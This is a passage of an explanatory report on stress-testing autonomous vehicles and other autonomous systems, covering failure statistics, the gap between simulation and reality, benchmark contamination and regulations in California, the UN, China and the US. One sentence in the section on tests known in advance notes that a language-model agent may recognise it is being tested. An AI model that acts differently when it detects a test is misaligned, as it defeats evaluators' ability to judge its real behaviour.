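| Demand spike | Learned | 1.32 | 0% | 1.31 |

A demand spike brings more lorries, so the corridor can complete more trips while serving a smaller share of those requested. The learned controller's score of 1.31 therefore does not show that it worked better under stress than without it. If demand doubles three hours into a ten-hour shift, total demand is 1.7 times normal. If every request becomes a trip, 1.32 times the normal throughput is about 78% of what the corridor would need to keep up. The true figure is slightly higher, because some late trips could not have finished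 within the shift anyway. For a demand spike, the share of requested trips completed would be a better measure than the throughput ratio.

Multiplying the two factors also gives a score that doesn't show what went wrong. The manual set-up scored 0.69 after an accident, and the assisted set-up scored 0.70 in a demand spike. The manual set-up completed 21% fewer trips than normal, while the assisted one completed 14% more, but each trip took 39% longer.

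The assisted set-up scored zero after the accident, although it still completed 84% of its usual trips. The score is zero whenever travel time more than doubles, so a trip that takes slightly more than twice as long scores the same as one that takes ten times as long.

When the charging station failed, the learned set-up completed about 97 trips an hour and the assisted one 84. Relative to their own normal levels, the assisted set-up scored 1.02 and the learned one 0.99. Martinez-Ferguson and colleagues conclude from these scores that the assisted set-up did marginally better, but five runs are too few to support a difference of 0.03.

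This disruption was also mild. A single failed station removes 3 of the corridor's 15 charging ports, and in a separate experiment, cutting the ports from 15 to 5 lowered throughput in the manual set-up by only about 5%. The score also leaves out lorries that run out of charge on the road. Their share reached 24% in the manual set-up and 6% in the learned one at the demand levels tested, so testers should report it separately.

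The learned set-up's steady travel times may be due more to the priority lane than to learning. The lane runs the whole length of the corridor and keeps its users out of ordinary congestion. None of the three set-ups combines the lane with a simple rule, such as opening it whenever traffic is heavy, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Martinez-Ferguson and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest that further work compare them with established methods.

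### How much 300 clean runs prove

Five runs can reveal a large effect but say little about rare failures. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails in about 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

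The bound holds only for the distribution from which the testers drew their scenarios. If all 300 runs were in moderate fog, they provide no bound for dense fog or a network outage. Runs from a failure-seeking search do not give an operational failure rate unless testers correct for how the search selected the runs, for example with importance sampling.

Runs are often not independent. Testers might take 30 junctions and run ten small variations at each. A car that handles the first variation will probably handle the other nine, so they add less information than nine new junctions would. With groups of m runs and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same group, n runs count as about

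n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 300 runs in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. Dividing three by 55 gives an upper bound of about 5.5%, more than five times the 1% bound for 300 independent runs.

The 5.5% bound is cautious because groups with the same correlation can fail in different patterns, some of which give a smaller bound. It fits a case in which failures are rare but hit about half of a group at once. If half the groups each had ten identical outcomes and the other half had independent outcomes, the correlation would still be 0.5, but the bound would be about 1.9%. Testers who do not know the correlation can count each group as one run, which gives a bound of about 10%.

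*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also points out that a run of successful tests can have pessimistic explanations, which an assessor needs other evidence to rule out. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a method in which assessors state how confident they are that successive outcomes are positively or negatively correlated, rather than choosing a single correlation. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the bound that is consistent with those beliefs.

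Measures of the worst cases need even more data. A CVaR for the worst 1% of 300 runs is the average of three numbers, so one unusual run can change it a lot.

### From the simulator to the road

More runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, 300 runs without a failure bound the failure rate only for a car with those better brakes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is creates false confidence. Simulator faults also create false alarms, and engineers then spend time repairing problems that the car does not have.

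To measure both errors, testers have to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. An invented set of 100 pairs might look like this:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 82 | 6 |
| Fails in the simulator | 8 | 4 |

The simulator and reality agree in 86 cases, but the simulator missed six of the ten real failures, and eight of the twelve failures it reported were false alarms. The physical tests of Apollo described earlier repeated only failures found in simulation, so they could fill in only the bottom row of such a table.

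Most research does not make this comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues list four areas where a study can measure the gap: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies covered more than one area, and three covered all four. Studying only one area can mislead, because a more realistic image may not change how the car behaves, while a small timing error can cause a collision in a test the car would otherwise pass if it is already braking late.

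An experiment with a small model car shows where the gap can arise. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared four kinds of test on indoor tracks with obstacles:

- In pure simulation, both the car and its surroundings were virtual.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moved around the room while its software received simulated sensor data.
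- In a mixed-reality test, the software received real camera and depth data with virtual objects added.
- In the physical test, everything was real.

Some failures that appeared in one kind of test did not appear in another. Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and the mixed-reality tests gave results closest to those of the physical tests. The evidence comes from two driving systems in two rooms, so the ranking may not hold for a full-size car at speed, when tyre grip matters more.

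The results fit those of *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study in which engineers from several companies judge a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough to test planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. For the same reason, a simple simulation of requests and answering times may be enough to find a support desk's limit, while a test of sun glare needs a realistic camera simulation.

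Testers can also run a scenario in two simulators and keep only the failures that occur in both. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) reports that failures are more valid when simulators agree on them. This removes some false alarms but does little to prevent false confidence, because two simulators can share an error. If both leave out reflections from wet roads, the car can pass in both and still fail on a real wet road.

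### Synthetic and natural shifts

Testers can stress a system by altering good data or by collecting data in naturally difficult conditions. Altered data is cheaper, but a system that copes with it may still fail in real conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions.

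They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better model usually does better on every test set. They fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on standard data, using models without any special training for robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on standard data and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data. If models with 80% on the standard set usually score 68% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of 4 points.

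Robustness to synthetic corruptions such as blur, noise and artificial fog correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and even its gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

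Taori and colleagues note that their result averages over many corruptions, and that some individual corruptions predicted natural shifts better than others. The photographs in ImageNetV2 were also not chosen to show bad weather. There is little reason to expect a model trained to cope with artificial fog to do better on new photographs taken on clear days, so the result is weaker evidence about real fog.

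*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness.

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
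| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable substitute for real ones. Their figures support this for snow, but not for fog or night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate what it tests.

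The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. Part of the 0.759 correlation may therefore come from better models scoring higher on both sets. Raw scores can still help a buyer choose among existing models, but they are weaker evidence that training a model on synthetic snow will make it safer in real snow. Showing that requires testing the model on real images before and after the training.

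### Tests that developers know in advance

A stress test can lose its value when developers train on the conditions it contains, even unintentionally. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in ImageNet-C, the benchmark described earlier, are common in the huge collections of web images used to train newer models. A high score may then reflect training on these defects instead of an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

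A new test uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that each show something else. Scores varied much more between models than on other common tests of this kind, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points compared with an average of about 10. But a car won't encounter distortions like the tiled picture on a real street, so the test measures general adaptability and is a poor substitute for testing in real fog.

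Driving benchmarks have a similar problem because they often reuse scenarios from training. Gerstenecker and colleagues show how a ranking can depend on this reuse, using results for three strong models that drive from sensor data.

| Model | Score on the established Bench2Drive test | New routes, familiar situations | New routes, unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
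| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 |

The models' ranking on the new routes is the reverse of their ranking on the established test. HiP-AD's score dropped by almost 13 points before it encountered anything unfamiliar. Tuning to the established test could explain this, but the two tests also use different roads, and a gap of one or two points between models may be chance.

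Test cases found by searching for one system's failures can also exaggerate a later system's improvement. Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because an older model, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. The images were hard mainly for ResNet-50, so models more accurate than it gained at least 8 percentage points on the set for each point gained on ordinary images. Similarly, a company that tests a new driving program only on the old program's failures may see a large improvement while the new program's own weaknesses remain untested.

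Testers can keep some scenarios secret and draw new speeds, positions and timings for each test. Once developers have seen a scenario, it can still serve as a regression test, but it no longer shows how the system handles unfamiliar conditions. Secrecy may not be enough for language-model agents, because an agent may recognise that it is being tested even when the scenario is new.

### Are stress tests arbitrary?

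Critics can argue that testers determine the result when they choose the stressor, the severity and the measure. The freight corridor example partly supports this, since the same run is a collapse by one measure and an 84% success by another.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that many severe tests put a car in situations where no vehicle with the same brakes could avoid a crash, then count the crash as the car's failure, and that other tests are so easy that even a reckless car passes. For example, a car that drives through a green light without changing speed may have checked the light or ignored it.

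They also question the assumption that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Of the eight publicly available driving programs they tested, most failed some easier tests after passing harder ones. A pass at the highest severity therefore doesn't prove safety at lower ones, and a pass mark set at a single severity is hard to defend. Testers can answer part of the objection by testing across the whole range of severities and showing, for each failure, that some feasible action would have avoided it.

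Field incidents help check whether the chosen stresses matter. Testers could have load-tested Waymo's support desk without an exact forecast of the San Francisco blackout, because the desk has the same limit whatever causes the requests. An ordinary rain test might have exposed the fault in Amazon's updated drones, and a long simulated traffic jam could have revealed the risk of empty batteries before the July gridlock.

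Wuhan provides less support, because without a published cause nobody can say which test would have reproduced the outage.

These cases weaken the objection that the choice of stressors is arbitrary, because power cuts, rain and traffic jams are ordinary and foreseeable. They do less to justify a particular pass mark. Using them as evidence also relies on hindsight, since it is easy to design a test for an accident that has already happened. A list of incidents omits the tests that would have predicted trouble that never came, and the public accounts do not show which tests the companies had run.

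A fairer check would have operators record their predictions before release, including the load at which they expect queues to grow and the weather in which they expect sensors to fail. After a year, they could count the warnings that came true, the false alarms and the incidents no test had predicted.

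## What regulators and test guides require

Operators are more likely to record such predictions if a regulator asks for them. Most current rules instead require a company to explain why one vehicle is safe, and let the company design the tests. California's new rules add several fleet-wide duties, but they do not specify how many simultaneous problems a fleet must handle.

### California's rules for driverless vehicles

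California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They took effect the same day, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice for manufacturers, although some duties started later. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly calls the rules the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018.

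The San Francisco blackout came late in the drafting of the California DMV's rules. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the second of three rounds of public comment closed on 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout, and the third ran from 21 January to 5 February 2026.

#### The safety case

Each applicant must describe its safety case. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It lists fourteen elements, and three of them come close to a stress test:

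- The company describes its testing, which may include how it covers unsafe scenarios that it knows about and those it has yet to discover.
- It explains what triggers a request for remote assistance and how quickly staff respond. It also gives the average and maximum delay on the connection, and describes how it tested that operations can tolerate these delays.
- It explains how it tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises.

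A company could meet the last requirement with a load test of its support desk, or with a tabletop exercise in which managers talk through an emergency and no requests reach the desk. Connection delay figures would not reveal an overloaded desk either, because they measure how long a message takes to arrive, not how long it then waits for an available assistant.

#### Miles driven

Companies must also drive a minimum distance on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles before moving to the next stage, and manufacturers of heavy trucks must complete 500,000.

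If failures are independent, driving 50,000 miles without one shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about one per 17,000 miles. The distance shows even less about how a large fleet would perform. The 829 Waymo vehicles in the blackout area could have covered it by driving about 60 miles each, but a few test cars could also cover it over several months without sending more than a few requests at once.

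#### Remote staff and fleet growth

The rules require remote assistants to have a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. A company must also tell the California DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants should be available at a given time. This is the most direct requirement in the rules about demand surges, but the company only has to describe its method. The rules set no minimum number of assistants and no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for one.

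The answer can also become outdated as a fleet grows. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an amended application for changes such as a new area, a new type of road, different operating hours or an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, but it does not list a larger fleet among these changes.

In the earlier invented example, 800 vehicles that each need help once per 40 driving minutes send 20 requests a minute to a desk that can answer 40. Doubling the fleet would bring the desk to its limit without triggering a new review. The company would have to notify the department of changes to its remote assistants, but here the problem arises because their number stays the same.

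A city may not learn from official notices that a company's fleet has grown. Before driverless testing, a company must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will use. The notice required before deployment covers the roads, dates, hours and operating conditions, but not the number of vehicles.

#### Emergencies

From 1 July 2026, companies applying to run light driverless vehicles must certify that remote staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the blackout, dispatchers once spent 53 minutes on hold. The rule doesn't set a number of simultaneous calls that staff must be able to handle, so an operator might comply in normal conditions but fail during a citywide emergency.

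Emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. Testers should measure separately how long the vehicles take to leave, because a car at a dark junction might receive the order within seconds and still be unable to move. The company also needs a working network to reach its fleet, and that network may fail in the same emergency.

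The rules partly address that risk by requiring a redundant communications network and a description of what happens if the connection degrades or fails. Their definitions do not specify how independent the second network must be, for example whether it may share masts with the first.

A company must also explain how a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car that stops in a traffic lane may qualify. For deployment, the California DMV asks how a failing vehicle would move a safe distance from active lanes, but only "to the extent practicable".

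#### What companies report afterwards

The rules require monthly reports on "vehicle immobilizations" during driverless testing. An immobilization occurs when a vehicle stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so that a person has to retrieve or drive it. The reporting requirement began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect.

Each report gives the time, place and length of the stop, which corrects the main weakness of the utilities commission's stoppage count, its failure to record duration. But the reports would omit more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the blackout, because a stop doesn't count as an immobilization if the vehicle drives on by itself. A car could block a junction for 40 minutes while waiting for a remote assistant and not be reported, as long as it then drove on by itself.

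Companies must also report whether several of their vehicles were immobilized at once within 50 metres of each other. That would identify a group blocking one street, but many of the cars stopped in an outage like Wuhan's might be farther apart. The California DMV could still find such an outage by comparing the dates and times of individual reports.

Two other reports can provide evidence about degraded sensing. One covers system failures that make a test driver take over, including those caused by weather or lost communications. The other covers hard braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, and records what object the system identified. An increase in braking for "no recognized object" on rainy days could indicate false lidar readings like those researchers have produced with simulated rain.

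The department sees the full reports and may ask outside experts to review a safety case. The public can request only a version from which the company has removed trade secrets and other confidential business information, with a justification for each removal. Outside researchers may therefore learn that a company ran a load test but not the load at which its service failed.

If operations become dangerous, the department can reduce a company's daily fleet in a chosen area, shorten its hours or exclude certain weather, and it can act immediately if the hazard is imminent. Reducing the fleet would directly relieve an overloaded support desk. However, the department first needs evidence of the danger, and without a load test that evidence may come from an incident.

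### The dispute over fleet-level proof

The California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, and the DMV's rules do not change its requirements, according to Inside Global Tech. The commission opened a rulemaking on these services in August 2025. After the blackout, it asked how many vehicles stopped, for how long and why, how the stoppages affected emergency services, and what companies had done to prevent a repeat.

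Waymo replied that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that it had already made improvements. It also said it had a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists available for the most serious events.

The first argument concerns individual crossings, which were not the main problem. The improvements are more relevant, since fewer confirmation requests would reduce the desk's workload. But the reply includes no results from testing them with hundreds of vehicles at once, so the commission would have to take their effect on trust.

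Access to data is also in dispute. At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data were confidential. Three weeks later it released the number of stoppages during the blackout, but said that this did not waive its confidentiality claim over the same data in its quarterly reports. It did not say how long the stoppages lasted, either then or at the city's March hearing.

The commission also asked whether companies should have to certify 30 days of road experience again after major changes to their operating conditions. Waymo opposed this, saying the requirement makes sense for newcomers but not for companies whose vehicles already have that experience. This argument is reasonable for driving skill but weaker for fleet operations, as Waymo's own confirmation rule showed once the fleet had grown.

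#### Proof for an earthquake

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

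An earthquake is a harder test than the blackout because it could knock out traffic signals, damage the mobile network, block roads and injure remote staff at the same time. The companies would also have no forecast, which they did have before the November 2026 storm. A fleet might still fail if the only thing fixed was its response to dark signals.

A regulator could test companies against a common earthquake scenario, as the Federal Reserve tests banks against a common recession scenario, although no test can prove that a fleet would handle every earthquake well. The scenario might specify that 60% of traffic signals go dark, half the remote staff become unavailable and the network fails for 30 minutes. Each company would use a simulated fleet and real staff to show how many vehicles remained in traffic lanes and for how long.

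Using the same scenario for every company would stop each one from choosing an emergency that suits its own system. But a scenario written for San Francisco might be a poor test for Phoenix, so the regulator would need to change the details for each city. It would also need to keep some of them secret, as with any reused test.

Cummings's proposal is easier to check, since an inspector can switch off one remote centre and see whether another takes over. The California DMV's requirements for remote assistants do not include a second centre. A backup would help if the first centre lost power, but it would not be enough if vehicles sent more requests than both centres could answer, so requiring one would not remove the need for a load test.

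### The United Nations, China and the US government

#### The UN regulation

A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for adoption. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety case and a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks. Authorities audit both and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems.

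This gives outsiders a larger part in testing than California does. The manufacturer still designs most of the evidence, but an authority or its appointed testing body examines it and can confirm some results itself. Other countries in the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle approval then accept the authority's approval. The United States and China are not part of the agreement, so the UN prepared a parallel version for countries like them.

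Track tests suit problems such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. They involve one automated vehicle and a few other road users, so they cannot overload a support desk or a city street. Evidence of such overloads would have to come from the safety case, if the manufacturer included it, or from monitoring after the fleet is in use.

#### China after the Wuhan outage

China's first response to the Wuhan outage was reportedly to halt new robotaxi licences. The reports came from unnamed people, not a published order, so the conditions for lifting the halt are unclear. The halt prevents fleets from growing while a shared weakness remains, but it does not test the vehicles already on the road.

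The draft national standard described earlier is more specific, because it would require a driving system to handle communication problems by itself. A one-car test could show whether the car reached a safe place, but not whether 100 cars would all choose the same parking area.

#### The federal road-safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The agency can investigate defects and seek recalls. Its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system covers degraded sensing, but the agency opened it only after four crashes.

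NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and California now asks for copies of those reports. This requirement does not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, even if hundreds of others stop at the same time.

In January 2025 the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. Independent review would reduce a company's control over the evidence, but a company that doubted its fleet would pass could stay out.

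### The Defense Department's guidebook

Military testers face some of the same problems with drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is a set of recommendations, not a directive. It covers military systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space. It excludes commercial products and software that takes no physical action, so it would not apply to a robotaxi fleet or an agent that orders spare parts.

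The guidebook mainly addresses independent government test teams, whereas under California's rules the manufacturer designs the tests and certifies the result. An independent team has less reason to avoid conditions in which the system might fail, although it may know less about how the system works.

An autonomous system has to observe, interpret, decide and act across a wide range of environments and missions without a human operator in continuous control to correct it. The Department of Defense adds that testers cannot know how opaque software will perform in scenarios they have not tested, and that requirements are often too vague or incomplete to test. For example, a team cannot test a requirement that a drone "operate reliably in bad weather" until someone specifies the weather and the acceptable result.

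The recommended methods include several that can expose a system to degraded conditions:

- Boundary testing looks for the point at which a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour.
- Failure-path testing examines how a system behaves after something has gone wrong.
- Adversarial testing confronts the system with an opponent that is trying to defeat it.
- Runtime assurance monitors the system in operation and can override it before it does something unsafe.

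The guidebook also recommends extensive simulation, combined with what the armed forces call live, virtual and constructive testing. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, both are simulated. A tester could fly four real drones alongside 200 simulated ones and have them all share one radio channel. This would show how the real drones respond to congestion without the cost or danger of flying the whole group.

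Testing continues throughout a system's life, from early models through the contractor's own tests and government tests to further tests after the armed forces have accepted the system. At each stage, new evidence should confirm or correct the models used before. Repeated testing could catch a change like the software update that made Amazon's delivery drones more sensitive to rain.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a binding policy that the guidebook discusses, requires tests to show that autonomous weapons function as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. An opponent can deliberately cause a correlated failure by jamming every drone's satellite signal, so military testers have a strong reason to look for shared weaknesses.

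### Two safety standards

Regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. California, for example, asks companies to follow relevant standards and best practices without prescribing one.

*ISO 21448* covers hazards that arise without any component failing. A camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Under the standard, developers should identify conditions that can trigger such errors, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. California makes the same distinction when it requests evidence about known and unknown unsafe scenarios.

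The standard covers many forms of degraded sensing, including fog, glare and unusual objects. It leaves broken components to other standards, so a failed power supply shared by two sensors is outside its main subject. It is also a poor guide to overloaded remote staff because it focuses on a vehicle and its surroundings.

*UL 4600*, whose drafting Koopman led, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Under the standard, a company should examine faults that could disable supposedly independent backups, and explain how the product detects and responds to degraded sensors. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

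The standard does not prescribe particular road tests or pass marks, so a robotaxi company can include a load test that would make no sense for a warehouse robot. This also leaves room for disagreement over which loads are credible, and the assessor may have no public scenario to judge the company's choice against.

### The four stresses compared

In the table below, "left to the safety case" means that a company must address the stress only if its own analysis identifies it as a hazard. For the two industry standards, "required" applies to a company that claims to follow them. The UN entries refer to the January 2026 draft.

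| Rule or guide | Demand surges | Correlated failures | Degraded sensing | Strategic congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Partly required: staffing method and 30-second answers to officials | Partly required: redundant network and a plan for losing the connection | Required: evidence for the stated operating conditions | Absent |
| UN draft | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Required | Left to the safety case |
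| NHTSA | Absent | Absent | No test before sale, but possible defect investigation | Absent |
| Defense Department guidebook | No separate chapter | Recommended in general terms: failure-path testing | Recommended: varied conditions and boundary testing | No separate chapter |
| ISO 21448 | Absent | Mostly outside its scope | Required | Absent |
| UL 4600 | Left to the safety case | Required: analysis of shared causes | Required | Left to the safety case |
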